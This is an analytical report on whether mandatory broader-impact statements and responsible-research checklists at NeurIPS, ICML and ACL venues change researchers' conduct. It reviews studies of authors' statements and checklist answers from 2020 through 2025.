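# Do mandatory risk and ethics checklists at AI venues change what researchers do?

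## What AI conferences ask authors, and how asking could change research

Since 2020 the largest artificial intelligence (AI) conferences have required authors submitting a paper to write about the effects of their work on society or to complete a form on risk, ethics and reproducibility. The organisers hope that researchers who expect these questions will take more care over their data, their experiments and how they release their results. Sceptics expect researchers to complete the form without changing how they work.

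AI conferences use two instruments to ask authors about the ethics and risks of their work. A broader impact statement, also called an impact statement, is a passage in the paper on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. A responsible research checklist is a form, submitted with the paper, on which authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about reproducibility, data, ethics and risk. Beside an answer, authors give a justification, which is a sentence or two of explanation or a pointer to the relevant section of the paper.

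### Why conferences can set such rules

AI researchers build their standing largely on papers at a few annual conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences rely on journal articles. These conferences peer-review full papers and publish only some of them. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) cover machine learning in general. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs separate meetings, including EMNLP, for research on language technology, or natural language processing (NLP). The ACL meetings share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review.

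NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, about one in four. A rule at a conference this large applies to more than twenty thousand papers at a single deadline, including the many that are later rejected. The conference's power is limited, however, because researchers can post a rejected paper online as a preprint, and a company can release a model without a paper.

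### From a proposal to a standing rule

The idea of using peer review for this purpose came from a group of computer scientists in the Future of Computing Academy of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body. In *It's Time to Do Something*, first published online in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) argued that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their inventions but pass over the harms, as if doctors wrote up treatments without mentioning the side effects. They proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support their claims about these impacts with references. As a first test of what counts as reasonable, the group suggested that authors address any relevant harm that the press had covered widely.

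The proposal included penalties. In one of its worked examples, reviewers reject a paper that predicts illness from social media data because it describes the benefits of early diagnosis but omits the effects of tracking on privacy. A paper could still be published if its authors admitted that it would do more harm than good, but the proposal said colleagues should count a pattern of such projects against a researcher when making hiring and promotion decisions.

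In 2020, NeurIPS required every author to include a statement of broader impact that covered ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The organisers told reviewers to check whether authors had addressed these adequately, but not to reject a paper on the statement alone, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) recount in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion did not apply to them. There were no established norms yet for a good statement. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference to VentureBeat in *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, expected them to take shape "over the next several conferences".

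The statement lasted one year as a separate requirement. In the blog post *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, programme chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) reported that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in where to discuss it. The chairs merged the impact question with a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019, and put the combined form into the document template so that authors would see it while writing. They wanted authors "to think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the limits and possible harms of their work. The 2020 statement had not counted towards the page limit, but from 2021 any discussion of harm did, though the chairs added a ninth page to make room.

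In natural language processing, the programme chairs of a 2022 ACL conference and their colleagues drew up the Responsible NLP checklist, based largely on the NeurIPS one. ACL Rolling Review now asks everyone who submits to complete it. In 2023 ICML gave authors guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist, but by 2024 its rules referred to an impact statement, which NeurIPS had dropped.

### The rules in 2026

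The 2026 NeurIPS paper template ends with sixteen questions, and the organisers desk-reject any paper that omits them, meaning they reject it without full review. "Yes" is generally preferable, but "no" or "not applicable" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors should add a short justification for every answer, which was optional in 2021. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will look badly on a "no" to two questions, neither of which is about harm: whether the abstract and introduction match what the paper delivers, and whether a paper with experiments gives enough information to reproduce them.

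Authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Under the guidance, they only have to discuss harms with a direct path from the work. For example, a paper that improves image generators should mention faked pictures, but one that speeds up neural network training in general doesn't have to. Answering "not applicable" amounts to claiming that the work has no effect on society. Other questions cover safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

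Nearly all of the sixteen questions are about what the paper contains. One exception is the question on the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, where authors state whether the research itself conformed to the code in every respect. Answering "not applicable" to this question means, oddly, that the authors have not read the code.

The instructions to reviewers are mild. According to the template, organisers will ask reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their judgement. In its handbook, NeurIPS tells them to "feel free" to use the checklist and to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harm.

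ACL Rolling Review has gone further in enforcing its checklist, which has eighteen detailed questions under five headings. A justified "no" is acceptable there too, but authors who systematically leave out section references or justifications face desk rejection. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has also listed misleading answers, and answering "yes" to everything, among the faults that can lead to desk rejection. It announced that it would publish the completed checklists of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025.

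ICML requires an impact statement in a separate section outside the page limit, and supplies a ready-made sentence for authors who see nothing that needs special mention. In *Research Ethics*, ICML asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly tied to their work, but doesn't require them to cover speculative uses of general methods in full. Both ICML and NeurIPS also run a venue ethics review, in which ethics reviewers give an extra review to papers that a technical reviewer or chair has flagged.

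### The steps between a question and a changed project

A question on a form could change research in five steps: authors answer it, they answer truthfully, they think about the issue, someone checks their answers, and the authors do something differently. Completing one step doesn't guarantee the next.

Suppose a team trains a model that estimates from a short voice recording whether the speaker has early Parkinson's disease. The team took its recordings from a video-sharing site and plans to put the model online for anyone to download.

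The authors answer every question on the checklist. They tick "yes" when asked whether they discuss the risks of the work and point to their limitations section, but the answer is false because that section deals only with background noise. The checklist still counts as complete, because completion means only that the form is present and filled in, whatever its quality.

A true checklist answer can inform readers even if the authors haven't thought about the risk. For example, a paper may contain a sentence on the privacy of voice data, as its checklist says, but only because a student pasted it from the group's previous paper an hour before the deadline. Nobody on the team connected it with the new model.

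Or the student does stop to think, and writes down that an insurer could screen callers for the disease without telling them. She misses that the speakers never agreed to any medical use of their voices, and no outsider notices because the reviewers study the accuracy figures and skip what she wrote.

In a last version, a reviewer does notice and objects. The authors add two candid sentences about consent, the reviewer is satisfied, and the team still releases the same model, built on the same recordings, to the public. The paper now shows adherence, meaning that a reader would judge that it meets the checklist item. Conduct is what researchers do in the work itself, through their choices about the topic, data, experiments, safeguards and release. It would have changed if the team had discarded the recordings, limited the model to clinics under an agreement, or dropped the project.

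The steps need not come in this order. The student's worry could persuade her colleagues to restrict the release even if no reviewer read a word, and a team that never reflected might restrict it because a chair made that a condition of acceptance. Reflection and checking are separate mechanisms and can fail for different reasons. Reflection depends on timing, because by the submission deadline the team has collected its data and trained its model, and can change only the release and the next project. Prunkl and colleagues likewise class the NeurIPS requirement as late and IRB review as early. ACL Rolling Review urges authors to read the checklist early because it "likely will positively influence the way you do your research". Checking depends on someone having the time to read, the competence to judge and the authority to withhold something the authors want.

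Medical publishing distinguishes between endorsing a reporting guideline and enforcing it. A reporting guideline lists what a paper on a given kind of study should report; CONSORT, for randomised trials, is the best known. A journal endorses a guideline when it recommends or requires it, whether or not it checks that authors follow it. A guideline is enforced when someone checks adherence and failure has a consequence. By these definitions, NeurIPS strictly enforces completion of its checklist, but beyond completion it mostly endorses the items on harm without enforcing them.

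### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for what happens when organisations follow a rule only on paper. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many procedures that do little for their work because those procedures bring legitimacy. Schools, hospitals and firms take on the rules that the surrounding society regards as proper, because outsiders support organisations that look proper. Such rules often conflict with one another or get in the way of daily work, so organisations let their daily practice differ from the formal rules. To keep this gap from causing trouble, they avoid close inspection, state their goals vaguely and trust everyone to act in good faith.

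Applied to a conference, the theory predicts near-universal completion, general wording, little inspection and unchanged projects. This can happen without cynicism, since organisers may believe in the checklist and authors may approve of it while both protect the time they need for reviewing and experiments. But the theory fits conferences imperfectly. Meyer and Rowan wrote about organisations that control their own staff, whereas a conference sets rules for people who work elsewhere and whom it sees once a year, at the end of a project. A rule that never influenced work in the laboratory cannot have become separated from it. Light inspection alone also does not prove decoupling, because reflection could change conduct even without close inspection.

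### What experience elsewhere led observers to predict

Prunkl and colleagues wrote when the first NeurIPS statements were only months old, and reasoned from older schemes: IRBs, ethics checks by conference committees in networking and security research, and the impact sections that research funders require. They identified anticipation, action, reflection and coordination as possible benefits. The people who build a method know its technical weaknesses and can anticipate some uses before regulators do. Their warnings would allow researchers to develop a remedy or change direction, and policymakers to legislate before the harm arrives. Over the years, reflection might produce a generation of researchers who set their agendas with society in mind. Reading the statements together would also help the field coordinate, by showing where researchers agree about a risk and where they do not.

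Their list of possible failures is longer. Statements could be uninformative, biased or speculative. A compulsory paragraph could trivialise ethics by suggesting that engineers can quickly settle questions that specialists find hard, and it could leave readers falsely reassured about any risk it omits. Researchers who find the task burdensome might turn against responsible research altogether, and the community might split along political or institutional lines. Adding the statement at the end of a paper could lead researchers to treat ethics as a box to tick. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, had dropped its separate "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project proposal.

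The most telling precedent they cite is an experiment by Owen and Goldberg with another British funder. Nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to submit a register of their project's environmental, health, societal and ethical risks. Most listed minor hazards such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews these applicants described themselves as "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This is evidence against the idea that asking earlier would be enough, because these researchers were asked before their projects began, with funding at stake, and most still listed minor hazards. It also suggests that thin answers can come from a lack of expertise as much as from unwillingness. If so, stricter penalties would produce longer answers but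 little more thought. Guidance could help, but Prunkl and colleagues observe that too little leaves authors unsure what to write and too much encourages boilerplate.

### The case for the requirement and the case that it is ritual

Supporters point out that papers already make predictions about society, because authors habitually justify their work by the good it will do. Hecht and colleagues therefore consider it ordinary intellectual rigour to ask for predicted harms too. They answer the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology by arguing that the field already accepts this uncertainty when it promises benefits, and that many harms were predictable. They say it was obvious years in advance, for example, that self-driving vehicles could put drivers out of work. They expected boilerplate and discouraged it, but still preferred it to the existing situation, in which papers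 almost never considered harm. Peer review suits the purpose because researchers already go through it. In *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues hoped that repeated practice would gradually improve the community's understanding of technology governance and its links with policymakers.

Critics who see the checklist as a ritual start with authors' incentives. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied the checklists of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and concluded that authors without clear incentives "do the bare minimum to be accepted". They argue that authors don't reflect on future uses because the form gives them no reason to, that ethics remains an afterthought kept separate from the technical body of the paper, and that the checklist has become "a lazy exercise of section pointers"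 that reviewers have no time to follow up. They consider this worse than wasted effort, because a completed form can make authors look compliant when they have neglected their profession's codes of conduct, which put the public first.

Hecht and colleagues compare a weak statement with no statement at all, so they can see progress in a bland paragraph. Jinnath and Zhao consider the same paragraph a failure because they compare it with what a conscientious professional owes the public. The two sides' arguments also have different weaknesses. Completed forms can reveal false or empty answers, but not whether a student dropped a dataset before submitting because she knew the question was coming. People who hope for a slow change in culture can always say it needs more time, which makes their claim hard to disprove.

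Jinnath and Zhao would keep the checklist, but they propose a minimum word count for justifications, a form that blocks contradictory answers, and closer scrutiny from reviewers of what authors write about risk. Only the last would require anyone to check the answers. With a word count, authors would have to fill the empty boxes, but an author in a hurry could do so by copying a longer sentence from their previous paper.

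## What authors write about societal impact when it is required and when it is optional

NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in 2020 and made it optional in 2021. Researchers have counted and read the statements written under each rule. Differences between the two years can't be attributed to the rule alone, because the conference changed the question, the guidance and the available space at the same time. The ACL meetings, by contrast, have since made a related section on a paper's limitations compulsory.

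### The compulsory statements of 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. They extracted each paper's impact section and recorded the paper's subject area and its authors' institutions and countries. Every paper had an impact section because NeurIPS required one in the final version of accepted papers. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) report in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that about 9% of papers lacked the section at submission.

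Authors could include the required section without discussing impact, and the shortest sections consisted only of the words "Not applicable". To separate real attempts from opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 papers, or 10%, as opt-outs. Another 74 cases were ambiguous, for example when authors implied that the requirement did not apply to them and then named a real application. Classing all 74 the same way would still have put the rate between 7% and 11%. The 60-word rule is a bigger weakness, because authors can write more than 60 words explaining why they have nothing to discuss.

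How often authors opted out depended heavily on the subject. They did so in a quarter of theory papers and nearly as large a share of optimisation papers, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. NeurIPS had told authors they could skip the discussion if their work was very theoretical, yet they wrote something in three quarters of theory papers. The variation by subject suggests that authors took some account of what their paper was about and did not treat the section purely as a ritual.

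The average statement ran to 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. NeurIPS had pointed authors to a sample statement of 191 words. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. The paper's author list included people whose main contribution was this analysis. Like the nanoscience applicants who brought in outside specialists, the OpenAI team wrote more because it had people to do the work. Most authors had no such help, and most respondents to a small survey reported spending less than two hours on the statement.

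Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors wrote more about benefits or harms. Using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, they counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", excluding negated uses. An average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and one statement in five contained no synonym of "negative" at all. The gap was proportionally wider between synonyms of "strength" (1.3) and "limitation" (0.6). The researchers call this a crude proxy. It can miss benefits and harms described in other words, such as a claim that a method could help hospitals or a warning about surveillance.

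### What the 2020 authors discussed

Nanayakkara and colleagues read the impact statements in random order and sorted passages into themes, revising the themes as they went. They stopped at 300 statements, when further ones added little new, and then counted how often the main themes occurred.

Efficiency came up most often, in 30% of the statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), privacy (19%), and a method's ability to generalise to new problems (15%). One statement in ten dealt with the environment. About 6% dealt with employment and productivity, and another 6% with the media, mostly faked images and misinformation.

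Several of these themes are qualities that machine learning researchers pursue anyway and report in the rest of the paper. Some authors connected them to society, for instance by noting that more efficient computation saves energy. Others presented a faster method as an impact in itself, which amounts to repeating the paper's technical argument under a new heading. The figure for bias also overstates how many authors meant discrimination, because some used the word in its statistical sense and others didn't make clear which sense they meant.

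The better statements were specific. One team had built an algorithm to plan the work of community health workers. They warned that its ability to plan thousands of cases at once could encourage health services to replace the workers with automated calls and texts. Another team worked on polygenic scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants. They noted that the scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry and could widen gaps in health. Prunkl and colleagues had hoped for this kind of anticipation, which requires authors to know both how a method works and where people would use it.

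Others wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research", or listed benefits with a short caveat at the end. One team ended by noting that any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and error) might have military uses, and that theirs was "no exception". Some argued that they had only improved an existing technique and so had not made misuse any easier. That may be true of a single paper, but if everyone in a subfield argues this way, nobody takes responsibility for a capability that the subfield builds in small steps.

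In 64% of the statements, authors indicated who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. In only 10% did they mention when the effects might occur, usually just as "immediate" or "long-term". Only a minority of statements included recommendations for avoiding harm. About a fifth included advice on making AI safer or more effective in use, such as checking a model's assumptions before applying it. About 6% included advice on fairness and 5% on privacy. When authors indicated who should act, they named practitioners, companies, policymakers or other researchers, and only sometimes themselves.

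Despite these faults, the requirement produced discussion of societal impact that would otherwise have been missing. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier study by Birhane and colleagues, which found that open discussion of benefits or harms to society was extremely rare in influential machine learning papers. But Nanayakkara and colleagues also infer from the statements' retrospective wording that most authors wrote them at the end of the project, too late to affect the work.

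### What happened when the statement became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss possible negative effects on society, but omitting this discussion was no longer a ground for rejection. Authors could also choose where to put it, so for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the accepted papers and their appendices for five phrases: "broader impact", "broad impact", "societal impact", "social impact" and "negative impact". They found a statement in 768 papers (32.9%).

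Set beside the 90% of 2020, this looks like a collapse. The figures rest on different rules and different methods of counting, however.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Separate section required | Discussion encouraged, plus a checklist question |
| Subject | Good and bad effects | Bad effects |
| Space | Outside the page limit | Inside the page limit, with one page added |
| How researchers found the text | By its section | By five key phrases |
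| What they counted | Over 60 words, or a shorter real attempt | Any passage found, including denials of impact |
| Result | 90% of 1,898 papers | 32.9% of 2,334 papers |

A search for phrases will miss authors who discuss harm in other words. To check for this, Liu and colleagues read a random 12 of the 1,566 papers in which the search had found nothing, and none of them discussed societal impact. But 12 is a small sample. If a fifth of the 1,566 papers did discuss it, a random 12 would still include none of those about 7% of the time, and the true share for 2021 would be about 46%, which is still only half the 2020 figure.

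The search could also match papers that don't discuss societal impact. "Negative impact" might refer to the effect of noise on accuracy, and a paper published with its checklist attached could match because the checklist question mentions "negative societal impacts". Liu and colleagues compared the output of an early version of their search with 72 papers and later read hundreds of the extracted passages, so they would probably have noticed if such errors were common.

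The drop was larger than it looks because the two studies count statements differently. In 18 of the 231 statements from 2021 that Liu and colleagues analysed closely, authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. Ashurst and colleagues would have classed many short denials of this kind as opt-outs. Leaving all of them out would lower the 2021 share to about 30%.

The other changes at NeurIPS complicate the comparison more than the counting does. Authors who had filled a section with the benefits of their work in 2020 had less reason to write one in 2021, when the conference asked only about harm. Space may also have mattered, since nearly a fifth of those who wrote about impact in 2021 did so only in an appendix, where the page limit did not apply.

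Authors were still prompted in 2021, because they had to state on the checklist whether they had discussed negative effects. Some may have thought about the question, concluded that it did not apply and written nothing in the paper. The 33% therefore does not measure how many authors thought about negative effects, or how many would have written about them without being asked. It is far above what earlier researchers observed before 2020. The checklist, habits formed in 2020 and growing public concern about AI could each explain part of that rise, but the data cannot separate their effects.

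Even with these allowances, the drop is too large for detection errors to explain. Many authors in 2020 evidently wrote about impact because they had to, and a year of doing so did not make it a common habit. A checklist question led authors to write much less about harm than a compulsory section had.

Authors can also answer the societal impact question without discussing society. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) justifies its answer in the NeurIPS checklist by describing "a deep benchmark analysis" of model selection and datasets. This is a single case, but it shows how little authors have to write.

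### What the volunteers wrote

The third who still wrote about impact wrote slightly shorter statements, though one might expect them to be the most committed authors and to write more. The median in the main text was 113 words, compared with 138 for all statements the year before. They now had to fit the discussion into the page limit, so the shorter length doesn't prove that they cared less.

Liu and colleagues analysed a random 30% of the statements (231). NeurIPS had asked about harms, but 36% of these authors discussed benefits, usually alongside the harms. In 14% of the statements, authors warned about malicious users, and in 18%, about people applying the method where it was unsuitable. The same few dangers recurred, most often faked media and surveillance. Authors often passed responsibility to future research or to practitioners, whom they told to take "care" without explaining how.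 Some wrote that their paper only had the same problems as the rest of its subfield.

Liu and colleagues read these passages as signs that authors felt powerless or declined responsibility. They worry that writing such statements could strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are out of their hands. That is plausible but untested, and some authors may have been right that they had little control. Someone who proves a result about clustering data can do little about who uses it, but that argument is weaker for a team that decides whether to release a finished model.

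The NeurIPS guidelines asked authors to discuss how to reduce any harm they identified. Authors proposed a way to do so in 26 of the 231 statements (11%) and had carried one out in five (2.2%). The proposals ranged from technical settings that would make it harder to extract hospital patients' data to a simple instruction not to use the method for harm. One of the five teams cited the environmental impact of training transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and offered its own faster algorithm as the remedy. Researchers often seek faster algorithms anyway, so concern about harm may not have motivated the work.

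If the sample is representative, about 17 of the 2,334 accepted papers contained a statement describing a safeguard already in place. This is a poor measure of what researchers did, because a team that had discarded a risky dataset or decided not to release a model might have mentioned it in the methods section or not at all.

### ICML's ready-made sentence

In 2020, some authors copied a line from the NeurIPS instructions stating that their work had no foreseeable societal consequence. ICML, which requires an impact statement, now supplies stock text that authors can use. Those who use it declare that they aim to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". They may use it word for word when the consequences are those already well established for progress in the field. ICML encourages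 authors to consider whether their paper needs more, and warns that the stock text will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

Jessica Hullman, who had worked on both studies of the NeurIPS statements, found the text slightly amusing. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, she thought it was close to what authors would believe without any requirement, that their work matters to society in more ways than they have room to discuss.

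The sentence still spares a theorist from inventing remote dangers, and a reader can recognise it at once and move on. A paragraph of vague remarks about privacy takes longer to read and may be no more informative. But the condition for using the sentence is a problem, because a well-established harm can still be serious. For example, everyone in the field knows that image generators can produce fake pictures, and an author could take that as a reason not to mention them.

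Under ICML's other rules, the stock sentence alone is not enough for some papers. In *Publication Ethics*, the organisers expect authors to acknowledge the risk of discrimination in papers on applications such as hiring algorithms. They also tell authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to address this in the impact statement.

There appears to be no published count of how many ICML papers contain the sentence, though one would be easy to make because the wording is fixed and the papers are public. ICML's 2026 rules also provide for publishing the submitted version of each accepted paper alongside the final one, so a researcher could check how many authors replaced the sentence after review. Without such a count, the presence of impact statements in ICML papers is almost no evidence of whether their authors considered societal impact.

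AI-use disclosures give some idea of how much authors copy statements. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined the passages in which authors explain how they used AI tools to prepare a paper. One identical passage appeared in 95 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. That is less than 1% of the 12,577 passages from that conference, but there were other duplicates. ICML officially permits authors to copy, so the share of copied impact statements there could be much higher.

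### Authors' concerns and the public's

Even a sincere statement covers only the harms its author thinks of. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) compared the concerns in 1,580 ethics statements from papers in the ACL's online archive with those that 200 people listed in a survey. They published the study in 2025 as *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*.

Only 10 of the 1,580 statements, or 0.6%, mentioned unemployment (the preprint misprints the percentage as 0.006%). This is surprising because Hecht and colleagues had used drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles as a model example of a predictable harm. A larger share of NeurIPS authors in 2020, 6%, discussed work in some form, but Nanayakkara and colleagues included claims about higher productivity in that figure.

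The survey is weak evidence about public opinion, because 41% of the respondents were professionals in the field. The comparison is also uneven, because members of the public can worry about AI as a whole, whereas an author writes about one paper. An author whose paper makes a small improvement to a grammar parser could reasonably leave out broad concerns such as mass unemployment.

But some harms come from the field as a whole and can't be traced to any single paper. If every author leaves them out as too remote, the statements together will contain almost nothing about them. Conference guidance reinforces this: NeurIPS now asks only about harms with a direct path from the work, and ICML exempts those that are well established. These limits make the task fair to individual authors but make the statements less useful for the coordination over shared risks that Prunkl and colleagues had hoped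 for.

### Whether one year was a fair test

Responding to pessimistic readings of the 2020 statements, Ashurst and colleagues argue that good practice takes time to develop, so nobody can judge a requirement's full potential from its first year, especially when it came with little guidance or warning.

The statements suggest that the guidance was inadequate. Authors understood the task in very different ways. Some discussed only effects on their own technical field, some considered only the next six months, and others wrote about reproducibility. Those who found four bullet points in the NeurIPS template sometimes followed them closely, which suggests that clearer instructions would have changed what people wrote. Ashurst and colleagues also suspect that some authors confused the statement with the "broader impact" sections of grant applications, where applicants advertise benefits. Authors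 also had reason to be unsure whether the statement could affect acceptance, because NeurIPS told them in one place that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement, and in another that it might reject papers for ethical reasons.

Guidance does less to change authors' incentives. Hullman, who found many of the statements "fairly vacuous", pointed out that authors gain little by being frank about harm and often lack the training to analyse it. She proposed that they discuss impact in the related-work section and cite existing critical research, since they already know how to find and cite papers. A commenter on her post objected that authors would cite any critical paper they could find at the deadline, and that everyone would then copy the same citations. Hullman offered her idea as a hypothesis that she thought could be tested.

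Authors had fuller guidance in 2021 and still rarely proposed remedies. This doesn't refute the argument for patience, because NeurIPS stopped requiring the statement when it improved the instructions. It never tested what a required statement with good guidance would produce after several years.

The closest thing to such a trial concerns limitations, meaning the weaknesses of the research itself. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to sort the contents into categories that people had reviewed, after checking that it agreed with human readers about as well as they agreed with one another. Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section while it was optional. EMNLP made it compulsory in 2022, and the share rose to 97.8%, then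 reached 100% at EMNLP 2025. The change is similar to the one at NeurIPS, but the measurement is more reliable because the researchers checked by hand every paper from after the rule took effect that seemed to lack the section.

The sections also came to cover more kinds of limitation. At ACL the average number rose from 1.6 in 2020 to 2.5 in 2022, while the section was still optional, and to 2.9 in 2023, when it was first required. The average stayed at 2.9 through 2025. The median length fell from 172 words in 2022 to 138 in 2023 and then barely changed. So authors adapted to the rule at once, and the sections differed little in later years.

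Much of the growth came from admissions about scope, such as having tested only certain models. Authors risk little by making these admissions, and the share of papers with them rose from about 30% to more than 65%. In 90 papers from 2025, the section stated no limitations, and in some cases it contained only plans for future work. Thaeprasit and colleagues caution that the spread of large language models in the same years could explain some of the shifts.

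This weakens the case that impact statements would have kept improving with time, though the comparison is loose. Researchers know the weak points of their own experiments and can list them without help. Few know as much about how insurers, employers or police forces would use their work, so researchers had more to learn about impact, and a few more years of writing statements might not have taught them.

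## How authors answer checklists and whether the answers match the papers

Authors write less on a checklist than in an impact statement. They tick a box and usually add a section number, so researchers can easily count the answers and can check many of them against the paper. This requires the completed forms, which the ACL conferences have mostly kept private. ACL (2023) published the forms of that year's accepted papers as an incentive for authors, and EMNLP did the same in 2025.

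Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 papers from the 2023 ACL conference for *ConfReady*. They found no checklist in 34 papers and a blank one in 114, so about one accepted paper in thirteen had no answers. Authors answered "yes" to every question on 23 checklists and named no section of their paper on 53. At the time, authors filled in the checklist as a separate PDF. Since February 2024, according to ACL Rolling Review, they have answered the questions while submitting the paper, which makes it harder to leave the whole form blank.

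### The forms from EMNLP 2025

In August 2026 Jinnath and Zhao published an analysis of the EMNLP 2025 checklist forms. The analysis covers 1,809 papers from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a companion collection for accepted papers that make a narrower contribution or test it less thoroughly. Each form has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers.

Five of the questions are parent questions, and the other 18 are child questions grouped under them. In part B, for example, authors first state whether they used or created any scientific artifacts, meaning code, datasets or models. If they did, they answer six child questions about citing the creators, licences, intended use, personal information, documentation and basic statistics. Parts C, D and E work the same way for computational experiments, human annotators or research subjects, and AI assistants. In part A, every author has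 to answer both child questions, one on limitations and one on risks.

Authors have to justify a "yes" or "no" to a child question, but not a "not applicable". If they answer "no", they can supply the missing information on the form. If the answer to the parent question is "no" or "not applicable", the child answers should be too, and they need no justification.

Extracting the answers was difficult because software that converts PDFs to text misread the ticks and scattered the justifications. Jinnath and Zhao's first attempt was correct about 75% of the time. They eventually gave a language model a text version and an image of each form, so it could take the ticks from the image and the wording from the text. When they checked 71 papers by hand, they found three errors in 2,911 items. Their counts of what authors ticked are therefore reliable, though what they infer from those counts is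 less certain.

### "No" and "not applicable" on risks

In 53% of main-track papers, authors did not answer "yes" to the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing the risks or social impacts of their work.

The checklist question is whether the paper discusses risks, so an author who answers "no" admits only that the paper has no such discussion. The author may still believe that risks exist, and may have thought them too familiar to repeat. Jinnath and Zhao therefore misdescribe these answers when they write that one in six authors "who claim their work carries no risks" left the justification empty. The main track had 223 "no" answers to this question, and the justification was empty for 17.1% of them, or just 38 papers.

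The 223 papers are only 12% of the main track. That leaves about 41% whose authors must have chosen "not applicable", which is in one way a bolder answer because it implies there was nothing to discuss. Authors have some grounds for choosing it. In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. Someone writing about the grammar of relative clauses could choose "not applicable" in good faith.

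But the same guidance defines risk broadly. It includes the environmental impact of training very large models and the neglect of some languages in favour of others, both of which can arise in research that is far from any product. It would be surprising if four papers in ten had no risks of this kind. Authors in a hurry also have a reason to prefer "not applicable", the only answer that requires no text. The counts don't show how many authors chose it for that reason. Someone would have to read a sample of these papers and judge whether the question applied.

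The 47% who answered "yes" can't all be counted as having discussed risks either. Jinnath and Zhao found papers whose authors pointed to a limitations section that discussed only technical weaknesses, the same false answer the invented Parkinson's team gave. Jinnath and Zhao do not report how often this happened.

### Ethics questions and reproducibility questions

Authors answered "yes" far more often to questions about artifacts and experiments than to those about risks or human participants. Jinnath and Zhao report that "yes" answers were less than a third as common in part D, which covers annotators and research subjects, as in the rest of the form. They conclude that authors practise reproducibility more than ethics.

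Comparing "yes" rates is unfair for part D, because many papers involve no annotators or research subjects. If a quarter of papers used annotators and all of them reported consent, pay and ethics approval, the "yes" rate would be only 25% even with perfect adherence. A fair comparison would include only papers whose authors answered "yes" to the parent question. Jinnath and Zhao apply this restriction to their analysis of justifications, but not to their comparison of "yes" rates.

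The result for personal information is more worrying. In part B, authors state whether they discussed checking their data for offensive content and for anything that identifies individuals. This question had the fewest "yes" answers in part B and the most "not applicable" answers on the entire form. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that many authors see no privacy issue because they use public datasets. But "not applicable" may often be wrong for these papers, because the question covers data that authors used as well as data they collected, and a public dataset of social media posts can contain many names.

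Nearly everyone can answer "yes" to the checklist question about limitations, because EMNLP requires a limitations section. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* forms published by Wu, Wahle and Mohammad (2025) and, for a paper at a different conference, by Martinelli, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) both have the sentence "This paper has a Limitations section" beside this question. The identical wording suggests that the submission system fills in the answer, though two forms are a small sample.

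Jinnath and Zhao also measured how often authors cited the same sections. They divided the number of section references on a form by the number of different sections, so a form with twelve references to four sections scores 3. The median was 2.25, and 132 forms scored above 4. The most extreme form had more than forty references to fewer than five sections. Such forms are tedious to verify, and Jinnath and Zhao take the repetition as a sign of laziness. But ACL Rolling Review tells authors that they can cite the same section for several questions, and a paper that describes its data thoroughly in one section will score high.

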